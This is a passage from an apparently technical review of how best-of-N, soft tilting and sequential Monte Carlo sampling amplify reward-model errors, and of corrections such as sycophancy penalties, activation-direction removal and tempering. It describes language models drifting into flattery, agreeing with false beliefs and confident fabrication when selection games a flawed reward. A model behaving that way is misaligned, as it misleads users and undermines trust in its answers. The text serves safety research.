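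Extreme errors therefore seem to be rare in current reward models, at least on tasks with checkable answers and for the numbers of draws researchers have tried. Flattery and confident fabrication could still be a problem, because they need only a small, consistent lead in reward to be favored. A pool of 32 responses is also too small to reveal errors in the top thousandth of the ranking.

### Better on average, with more false acceptances

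Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, report a result that looks contradictory. As $N$ rose from 1 to 32, average true reward increased, but the number of false acceptances rose from 104 to 210. A false acceptance is a selected response that the reward model scores as acceptable although it isn't. (The text describes 1,000 test prompts, but the results table for 32 draws adds up to 2,000 cases, so the counts are safer to use than any rate.)

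In this small experiment, a language model with 270 million parameters continued the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and a continuation counted as acceptable if it was more positive than negative. The reward model learned from simulated choices that included the option of rejecting both responses, so a score of zero marked the borderline of acceptability. Scores learned from ordinary paired comparisons have no such fixed reference point.

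Both trends can occur together because prompts differ in difficulty. More draws give the sampler more good responses to choose from on an easy prompt, but on a hard prompt, where nearly every draw is bad, they mainly increase the chance that the reward model overrates a bad one.

Suppose that on 90% of prompts, going from 1 draw to 32 raises average true reward from 0.4 to 0.6. On the other 10%, every response is bad, average true reward stays at −0.5, and each response has a 5% chance of a positive score. Average true reward over all prompts rises from 0.31 to 0.49. But on that 10%, the chance that the highest-scoring response has a positive score rises from 5% to $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. False acceptances therefore rise from 0.5% of all prompts to 8%.

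The number of bad outputs in this example stays the same, but most of them now carry a passing score. Rho and Lee's result should be read the same way, because they do not report how many bad responses were selected at $N = 1$. This causes harm when something downstream relies on the score, such as a filter that sends low-scoring answers to a human. At 32 draws, such a filter would have passed 54% of the unacceptable responses it received.

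Their remedy is to raise the passing score as the number of draws grows, from 0.26 at 4 draws to 0.75 at 32. Together with a rule that stops sampling halfway if a candidate already passes, this cut false acceptances from 210 to 63 and lowered average true reward only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. But the stricter threshold also increased the number of acceptable responses rejected from 74 to 548.

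### Best-of-N and its softer versions

If one of 16 candidates leads by three points and the rest are tied, best-of-N always picks it, while soft best-of-N picks it 57% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 96% at $\beta = 2$. Sometimes picking another candidate limits the damage when the top score is an error, but loses some of the benefit when that score is accurate.

If best-of-N overshoots, a developer can weaken it only by drawing fewer candidates. With a soft version, the developer can keep all the candidates and lower $\beta$ until true reward peaks. But Khalaf and colleagues note that if $N$ is too small to reach the peak at any $\beta$, ordinary best-of-N is the best available setting.

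Choosing $\beta$ is hard when tilting on raw scores, because a one-point gap can mean different things for different reward models. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by tilting on percentiles. The odds between two responses then change by a factor of at most $e^\beta$, and an output that scores 500 points too high gains no more than one that scores just enough to rank first.

They also propose best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with a random number of draws. Its output distribution is within 0.007 in KL divergence of the exact percentile tilt at the same average percentile. It can therefore closely approximate, with little compute, a target that is otherwise hard to sample from, and its samples will include whatever flattery and fabrication that target contains.

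### What can go wrong when the sampler scores unfinished text

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) differs from these methods because it selects among partial responses during generation. This can produce responses that independent draws would almost never contain. For example, a response that requires three unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of 0.1%, so 16 independent draws contain it 1.6% of the time. If SMC runs 16 partial responses and, after each step, copies one that made the unusual choice into every slot, the chance of completing all three steps is $(1 - 0.9^{16})^3$, or 54%. Best-of-N can raise the probability of a response at most $N$-fold, but here SMC raises it about 540-fold. If the reward model favours each step toward a rare harmful output, the common failures may stop protecting against it sooner than they do under best-of-N.

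The quality of the intermediate scores matters a great deal. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues show that scoring only the text written so far, without looking ahead, generally gives the wrong distribution over openings, and that the error can be large. Their look-ahead estimate becomes more accurate with more trial continuations, but it takes extra computation, so their sampler still generates text using the scores that don't look ahead.

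Small errors in the estimate can also compound, so Zhu and Lu's guarantee requires the errors to shrink as responses get longer. If the estimate is 1% too high at each of 1,000 steps, the value assigned to the opening can be wrong by a factor of about 21,000. At 0.1% per step, the factor is 2.7. Zhu and Lu also prove that using the estimate to guide a single partial response can't reproduce the target to arbitrary accuracy unless the estimate is perfect.

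SMC could plausibly create a safety problem by committing too early to openings that sound agreeable or certain. "You're right to be concerned" could lead into a correction or a capitulation, and "The answer is" could introduce a fact or an invention. Suppose that 5 of 16 partial responses open by agreeing with the user, and that a reward model trained on finished answers gives agreeing openings three times the weight in each of three rounds of selection. On average, about 15 of the 16 responses then agree, and only one or two sceptical ones last long enough to give the reasons that could earn them a high score.

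Repeated scoring can make this worse. In the formulation of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, the weights from all the checkpoints multiply together. If each weight uses the raw reward of the text so far, the reward for a pleasant opening counts again at every checkpoint. A lead of half a point at ten checkpoints has the same effect as a lead of five points on the finished response, which at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds by 148. Designs that count only the change in score since the last checkpoint avoid this.

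The effect on sycophancy and false certainty is inferred from the mechanism, and neither paper measures it. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested code, mathematics and science questions, and Zhu and Lu analysed reasoning tasks. The effect could also be the opposite, since an agreeable opening sometimes leads to a tactful correction, and a reward model might give higher scores to openings that suggest a careful answer will follow. With accurate look-ahead scores and enough partial responses, SMC would approach the same tilted distribution as soft best-of-N, and any remaining bias toward agreement or certainty would come from the reward and the base model.

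## Can the link between harm and reward be broken?

A more accurate sampler matches the tilted distribution more closely, including any flattery and fabrication in it. To reduce these, a developer has to change the scores or the rule for choosing among candidates. Most of the methods below reduce the problem they target, but they differ in their side effects and in whether they still work when the base model regularly produces the harmful output.

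### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues accept the base model's rate of sycophancy and try only to stop the tilt from increasing it. Many distributions meet that condition, including the base model itself, so they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tilted distribution.

Let $a$ be how often a candidate distribution $q$ agrees with a false belief, and $p_\beta$ how often the tilted distribution does. The divergence between the two splits into three parts:

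$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\beta) = \left[a\log\frac{a}{p_\beta} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p_\beta}\right] + a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_1\|\pi_{\beta,1}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_0\|\pi_{\beta,0})$$

The subscripts 1 and 0 mark the distributions within the agreeing and correcting responses. The last two terms are zero if $q$ keeps the tilted distribution's proportions within each group. The bracket depends only on the rate of agreement and is smallest when $a$ is as close to $p_\beta$ as the condition allows. If the tilt has raised agreement above its base rate $p$, the best choice is therefore $a = p$.

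The ideal correction thus changes the balance between the two groups and nothing else. Subtracting the same number $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing response does exactly this. It multiplies their average weight $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the odds of agreement after tilting become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1\,e^{-\beta\lambda}}{m_0}$$

These match the base model's odds when $e^{\beta\lambda} = m_1/m_0$. If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, the tilt already reduces agreement and no penalty is necessary. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore

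$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the following invented example, the base model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time.

| Response | Proxy reward | Base model | Tilt at β = 1 | Tilt at β = 1 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly | 3 | 10% | 37% | 19% |
| Agrees curtly | 0 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Corrects with reasons | 2 | 40% | 54% | 70% |
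| Corrects curtly | 0 | 40% | 7% | 10% |

Here $m_1$ is 10.5 and $m_0$ is 4.2, which gives a penalty of 0.92 points. The ordinary tilt nearly doubles agreement, and the penalty brings it back to 20%. Mean proxy reward rises from 1.10 to 2.18 without the penalty and to 1.98 with it, so about four-fifths of the gain remains.

But warm agreement still rises from 10% to 19%. The penalty controls how often the model agrees but not how it agrees, and most of the remaining sycophancy is the warm, more appealing kind.

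The right penalty also depends on the tilt strength. For a very weak tilt it is 0.5 points, the difference in mean reward between the groups. If a developer kept the 0.5-point penalty at $\beta = 2$, agreement would rise to 40%.

Calculating $\lambda^*$ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising above the base model's, but agreement can still rise sharply on some prompts. In the earlier example of a base model that agreed half the time, tilting lowered the average rate, so the single penalty would be zero, even though agreement rose to 98% on the prompts where it scored higher than correction.

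The penalty also needs a way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest a language-model judge, a small trained classifier or a classifier that reads a model's activations. They warn that responses often imply a stance without stating it, and that optimisation can exploit the detector's mistakes. These mistakes matter more when the tilt is strong. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing response in ten, whatever the response's score. If $m_1/m_0$ is 2.5, the odds of agreement rise by 15% despite the penalty. If the ratio is 50, they rise almost sixfold, and the detector misses about 85% of the agreeing responses that remain.

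The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so detecting agreement is also not enough. Unless the system can reliably tell when users are wrong, the penalty also suppresses agreement with users who are right. A system that could tell would already solve much of the problem.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction on a real model from start to finish. They leave open how much better the minimal penalty would perform than a cruder one.

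### An experiment with a cruder penalty

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried such a penalty with best-of-N. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from the internal activations of UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward. They chose the multiple so that, across 32 responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward.

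In the test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 gave feedback on each of 300 poems three times, once when the user said they liked the poem, once when they said they disliked it, and once when they stated no opinion. GPT-4 then judged which feedback was most positive. The measure of sycophancy was how often the feedback was more positive when the user liked the poem than the feedback given with no stated opinion, minus how often it was more positive when the user disliked the poem.

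As the number of candidates grew to 32, this gap widened under the original reward and narrowed under the corrected one. So even an imprecisely tuned penalty can reverse the effect of best-of-N on a behaviour.

Papadatos and Freedman left the penalty's effect on feedback quality to later work. Because there is no correct verdict on a poem, the experiment also could not show whether the penalty suppresses agreement with users who are right.

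### Deleting a feature from the reward model

Fein and colleagues did measure that cost. They also work with the reward model's activations, but they delete a feature instead of penalising it.

For each response, a reward model computes a long list of activations, $h$, and its last step turns them into a score. To find the feature for hedging, the team gave the reward model pairs of identical answers, one with "I'm not entirely sure" and one without. They averaged the activations for each version, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length one. This gives a direction $d$. The correction removes the part of the activations that lies along it:

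$$h' = h - (d\cdot h)\,d$$

If the last step is a weighted sum, $r = w\cdot h$, the score changes by $-(d\cdot h)(w\cdot d)$. This removes the contribution of direction $d$ and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. The method needs only several hundred labelled questions and no retraining.

The correction works well for hedging. Before the correction, hedging the correct answer reduced the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points. Afterwards, the loss was at most 1.8 points. The reward models also scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct one in 46–70% of comparisons on average, up from 5–34%.

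The reward models' scores for hedged answers also began to depend on whether they had ranked the correct answer first. On questions where a reward model had done so, it still scored the direct version higher in all 20 combinations of reward model and question set. Where it had ranked a wrong answer first, it scored the hedged version of the correct answer higher in 18 of the 20. A general penalty on hedging had apparently hidden useful information about the reward model's uncertainty.

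Removing the reward model's penalty for hedging should stop a weak tilt from making confident errors more common, provided that errors are still penalized. By the rule given earlier, direct wrong answers become more common only if the penalty for hedging is large enough relative to the penalty for errors. But if the reward model can't detect an error at all, removing the hedging penalty leaves confident fabrications as common as they were in the base model.

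The length correction raised the four newer reward models' accuracy on padded correct solutions by 2 to 19 points and hardly changed it on concise ones. In best-of-N, it also reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length among 64 responses to the same general request, from 0.10 to 0.04.

Removing the length, position and hedging features together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues' statistical test allowed a loss of up to five points, and no single reward model lost more than 2.3 points under any of the corrections.

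Deleting too much of the component can destroy useful information. In the test with labels such as "confidence: high", removing all of it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged.

### Why the same method fails for sycophancy

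Fein and colleagues built a direction for agreement in the same way, from answers that did or did not match the user's suggestion. The table gives averages over four question sets. The middle column covers questions that the reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion, and the last column covers those it ranked wrongly.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
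|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |

In every case, helpful agreement fell by more than harmful agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B mostly stopped benefiting from correct suggestions but still followed wrong ones half the time.

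The difference lies in how the reward models represent the two features. A hedge looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so one direction captures it. In most of the reward models, a linear classifier could separate hedged from direct answers almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance once that direction was removed. The classifier was much worse at separating agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There seems to be no single direction for agreement with a wrong user that the method could remove.

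Papadatos and Freedman's success with poems is consistent with this, because their probe only had to make feedback less sensitive to the user's opinion. With factual questions, a correction also has to preserve agreement when the user is right, and for that the reward model must use the information it encodes about the answer.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Another approach keeps the reward model as it is and lowers the scores of responses that look unusual. The reasoning is that reward models make their worst mistakes on text unlike their training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network on ordinary responses from the base model to predict the reward model's activations at an intermediate layer. This network predicts badly on text unlike its training examples, so they use its squared error to measure how unfamiliar a response is and subtract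 a multiple of that error from the reward.

They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an OpenAssistant reward model and up to 512 candidates. The second network received only responses to grade-school math problems.

| Accuracy with 512 candidates | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
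| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On grade-school mathematics, accuracy under the reward alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell, and the penalty prevented most of that fall. On the other two sets, choosing the most ordinary response worked better than using the reward at all. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one printed example, the response with the highest reward was wrong and lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it from first to 996th out of 1,000.

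Yu and colleagues expect similar results on safety tasks. That seems plausible for strange outputs that exploit the reward model, but not for flattery or fabrication that the base model regularly produces. The second network trains on the base model's ordinary responses, so it learns to predict common harmful responses as well as harmless ones, and the penalty is nearly the same for both.

A penalty for unfamiliarity can make a common harm more frequent by suppressing an output that would have displaced it. In the earlier example with the strange string, flattering falsehoods fell to 11% of outputs at $\beta = 4$ because the string made up most of the rest. If the penalty lowers the string's score to zero, the falsehoods rise to 98%.

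A developer could instead train the second network only on honest answers, so that familiarity would measure how closely an answer resembles them. Yu and colleagues did not test this. It might not work, because a fabrication in the same style as a true answer could look just as familiar.

### Tempering the base model and calibrating the weights

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give the base model an adjustable weight as well. Their distribution is

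$$\pi_{\alpha,\beta}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary tilt. Larger values favour responses to which the base model assigns high probability, and smaller values reduce the base model's influence. To sample from this distribution, they draw candidates from the base model, add $(\alpha - 1)\log\pi(y \mid x)$ to each candidate's tilted score $\beta r$, and choose one with probability proportional to the exponential of the total.

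For two individual responses with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the tilt strength at which a rarer, better-scoring response catches up becomes

$$\beta^* = \frac{\alpha\log(p_1/p_2)}{r_2 - r_1}$$

Setting $\alpha = 2$ therefore doubles the tilt that the strange string needs to overtake the flattering falsehoods, if each is a single response.

Tempering helps against a common harm only if the base model is more likely to give the honest answer. In the vitamin example from the beginning, the base model corrected the user kindly 50% of the time and made up a dose 10% of the time. At $\beta = 2$, the made-up dose reached 57%. With $\alpha = 2$ it reaches only 22%, because squaring the probabilities widens the honest answer's lead. If the two answers swapped probabilities, tempering would favour the made-up dose. So tempering, unlike the penalty for unfamiliarity, can restrain a harm that appears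 in one response out of ten, but not one that is the base model's usual answer.

The full method, SLOP, combines several language models and reward models, each with its own weight. It sets the weights by maximising average true reward on a small set of prompts with true scores. HedgeTune is essentially the special case in which $\alpha$ stays at 1 and $\beta$ cannot be negative. SLOP allows negative weights, which are useful if a reward model is reliably wrong.

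In a test on grade-school mathematics with four small language models, 200 prompts were enough for calibration. When the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model generated the candidates, average accuracy was 43.7% without selection, 59.4% with the strongest form of best-of-N and 60.1% with SLOP. Always taking the candidate with the top combined score gave 62.8%.

This calibration can reduce a common harm if the true scores penalise it and at least one of the combined models can detect it. Adding more reward models with the same bias helps little. Wang and colleagues analyse a case with two possible answers and several equally good models. If each model is right 84% of the time, four with independent errors are right 98% of the time together. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four are right 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise that above 92%. Reward models that learned from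 similar human judgments probably share many errors about flattery.

The weights are also the same for every prompt, so they cannot suit both the prompts where agreement gets too high a score and those where it does not. Wang and colleagues tested SLOP only on question answering and mathematics, and list hallucination and safety as future work.

### Rewards whose weights people can read

A bias is easier to correct if someone can see it in the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built rewards from explicit criteria. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act. Language models score each response on these items, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The experiments used 89 of the items, mainly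 those whose scores varied among responses.

Some items require a comparison. For sycophancy, the grader compares the response with new ones generated after the user's opinion is removed from the prompt, because the original agreement may be sincere.

Three language models each ranked responses with the constitution as a guide, and the initial weights were fitted to these rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. An ordinary reward model trained on Gemma's rankings might well have learned the same preference without anyone noticing.

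Gaebler and colleagues then replaced this weight with a penalty of increasing size. For each prompt, they selected the candidate with the highest reward, and they fine-tuned the model on the selected responses. The selection step is best-of-N, so the experiment is closer to tilting than most training studies are. They then had the models rate the same text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. The difference between the ratings shrank substantially in all three models, including on arguments, which the training did not cover. Some difference remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

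Developers can also prevent such preferences by requiring every desirable item to have a weight of at least zero and every undesirable item a weight of at most zero. This does not guarantee a negative reward gap, because sycophantic responses may score well on other items, such as warmth or helpfulness. In the supplement example, recommendations lost 0.2 points directly but still became more common under a weak tilt, because they usually came in well-written answers. Shapira and colleagues' formula gives the penalty that would be enough, since it includes everything that affects the two groups' scores.

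The choice of criteria can also block most of a bias. In another experiment, the team altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the fine-tuned models. The criteria-based reward passed on little of it, because its item on discrimination measures unequal treatment but not which gender benefits.

Readable weights do not remove conflicts between goals. When the team raised the reward for fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also more harmful. Readable weights at least let the developer see this trade-off and choose deliberately.

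The method depends on its list of items and its grader. Gaebler and colleagues note that optimisation may exploit any behaviour the list omits. They did not test the rewards in reinforcement learning, where continued training could find such gaps. Scoring dozens of items for every candidate would also make the method slow for large-scale sampling.

### When a correction creates another bias

A correction that works as intended can still have harmful side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a length penalty reduced accuracy in one experiment. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and repeated each setting four times.

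| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have concluded that the training fully succeeded. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

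The covariance rule explains why this can happen. Let $C$ be the confidence a response expresses and $L$ its length in hundreds of tokens. When a weak tilt uses the reward $r - \lambda L$, average confidence changes by about

$$\beta\left[\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(C, r) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(C, L)\right]$$

Hedging takes words, so confident responses tend to be shorter and the second covariance is negative. The length penalty therefore raises confidence, even if the original reward doesn't depend on it. If a hedge adds 15 tokens, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens lowers the response's reward by 1.2 points, and a tilt at $\beta = 1$ then cuts the odds of hedging by a factor of 3.3.

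Trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose only slightly, so shorter answers may also have harmed accuracy in some other way.

A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. The same paper examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. But in the training experiment, the penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

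### Why benchmarks on fixed data cannot detect the problem

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by what happens to true reward and to unwanted features other than the target:

| True reward after the correction | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Displaced bias |
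| Falls | Overcorrection | Displaced bias with harm |

The paper proves that no benchmark on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, displaced bias and overcorrection. The proof constructs four base models and keeps everything else the same, including the reward, the correction and the benchmark data. Any such benchmark then gives the same score in all four cases, but optimisation leads to a different outcome in each. The result holds even if the benchmark has access to the true reward.

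The effect of correcting the reward depends on what the base model writes. If one base model's longer answers contain careful hedges and another's contain padding, a length penalty removes hedges from the first and padding from the second. A benchmark whose responses come from other models gives the corrected reward the same score in both cases.

For tilting, a developer can work around the theorem with relatively little effort by drawing many responses per prompt from the actual base model, scoring them, and weighting each by $e^{\beta r}$ with and without the correction. This estimates both tilted distributions from the same sample, but it misses outputs too rare to appear in that sample.

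The paper also reviews 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. None has enough reported evidence to show that it works without side effects. Five reduced true reward in at least one setting. Another 12 showed an improvement on optimised outputs, but their evaluations did not measure enough other features. The evaluations of the remaining 13 did not measure true reward on optimised outputs.

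The 30 methods did not necessarily fail, because the standard counts any change in another unwanted feature as a side effect, even an improvement. But confidence on optimised outputs was not measured for any of the 30, and correcting for length is quite likely to change that confidence.

### Testing the outputs that selection produces

The recommended test is to optimise against both the original and the corrected reward, starting from the same base model, and compare the outputs. The developer can use best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning. The comparison should cover at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer then repeats the test with a base model from a different family, because the outcome can depend on the base model.

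The paper applied part of this test to two existing corrections for length. One fits a curve to reward against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the reward. On general requests, this reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N compares, three of the five reward models ended up with a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of short answers. On mathematics problems, the correction lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's best-of-N accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

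The other correction, Fein and colleagues' method, improved the selected responses to general requests for four of the five reward models, according to an automated comparison that adjusts for length. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the corrected selections won only 46% of comparisons against the original ones.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also recommends reporting how much a correction changes the overall scale of the scores. Halving every score has the same effect on a tilt as halving $\beta$, so a correction may seem to reduce harm only because it has weakened the tilt. For one of the Skywork reward models, removing the hedging feature reduced the average lead of good responses over bad ones from 20.2 points to 5.2, so at the same $\beta$ the corrected tilt would be roughly a quarter as strong. A fair comparison would adjust $\beta$ until both versions had moved equally far from the base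 model. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking of the outputs.

All of these tests need some measure of true reward. An answer key can provide one for trivia questions, but not for advice about a quarrel. A developer can measure whether the advice has become longer, more confident or more agreeable, but needs independent human judgment to decide whether it has improved.
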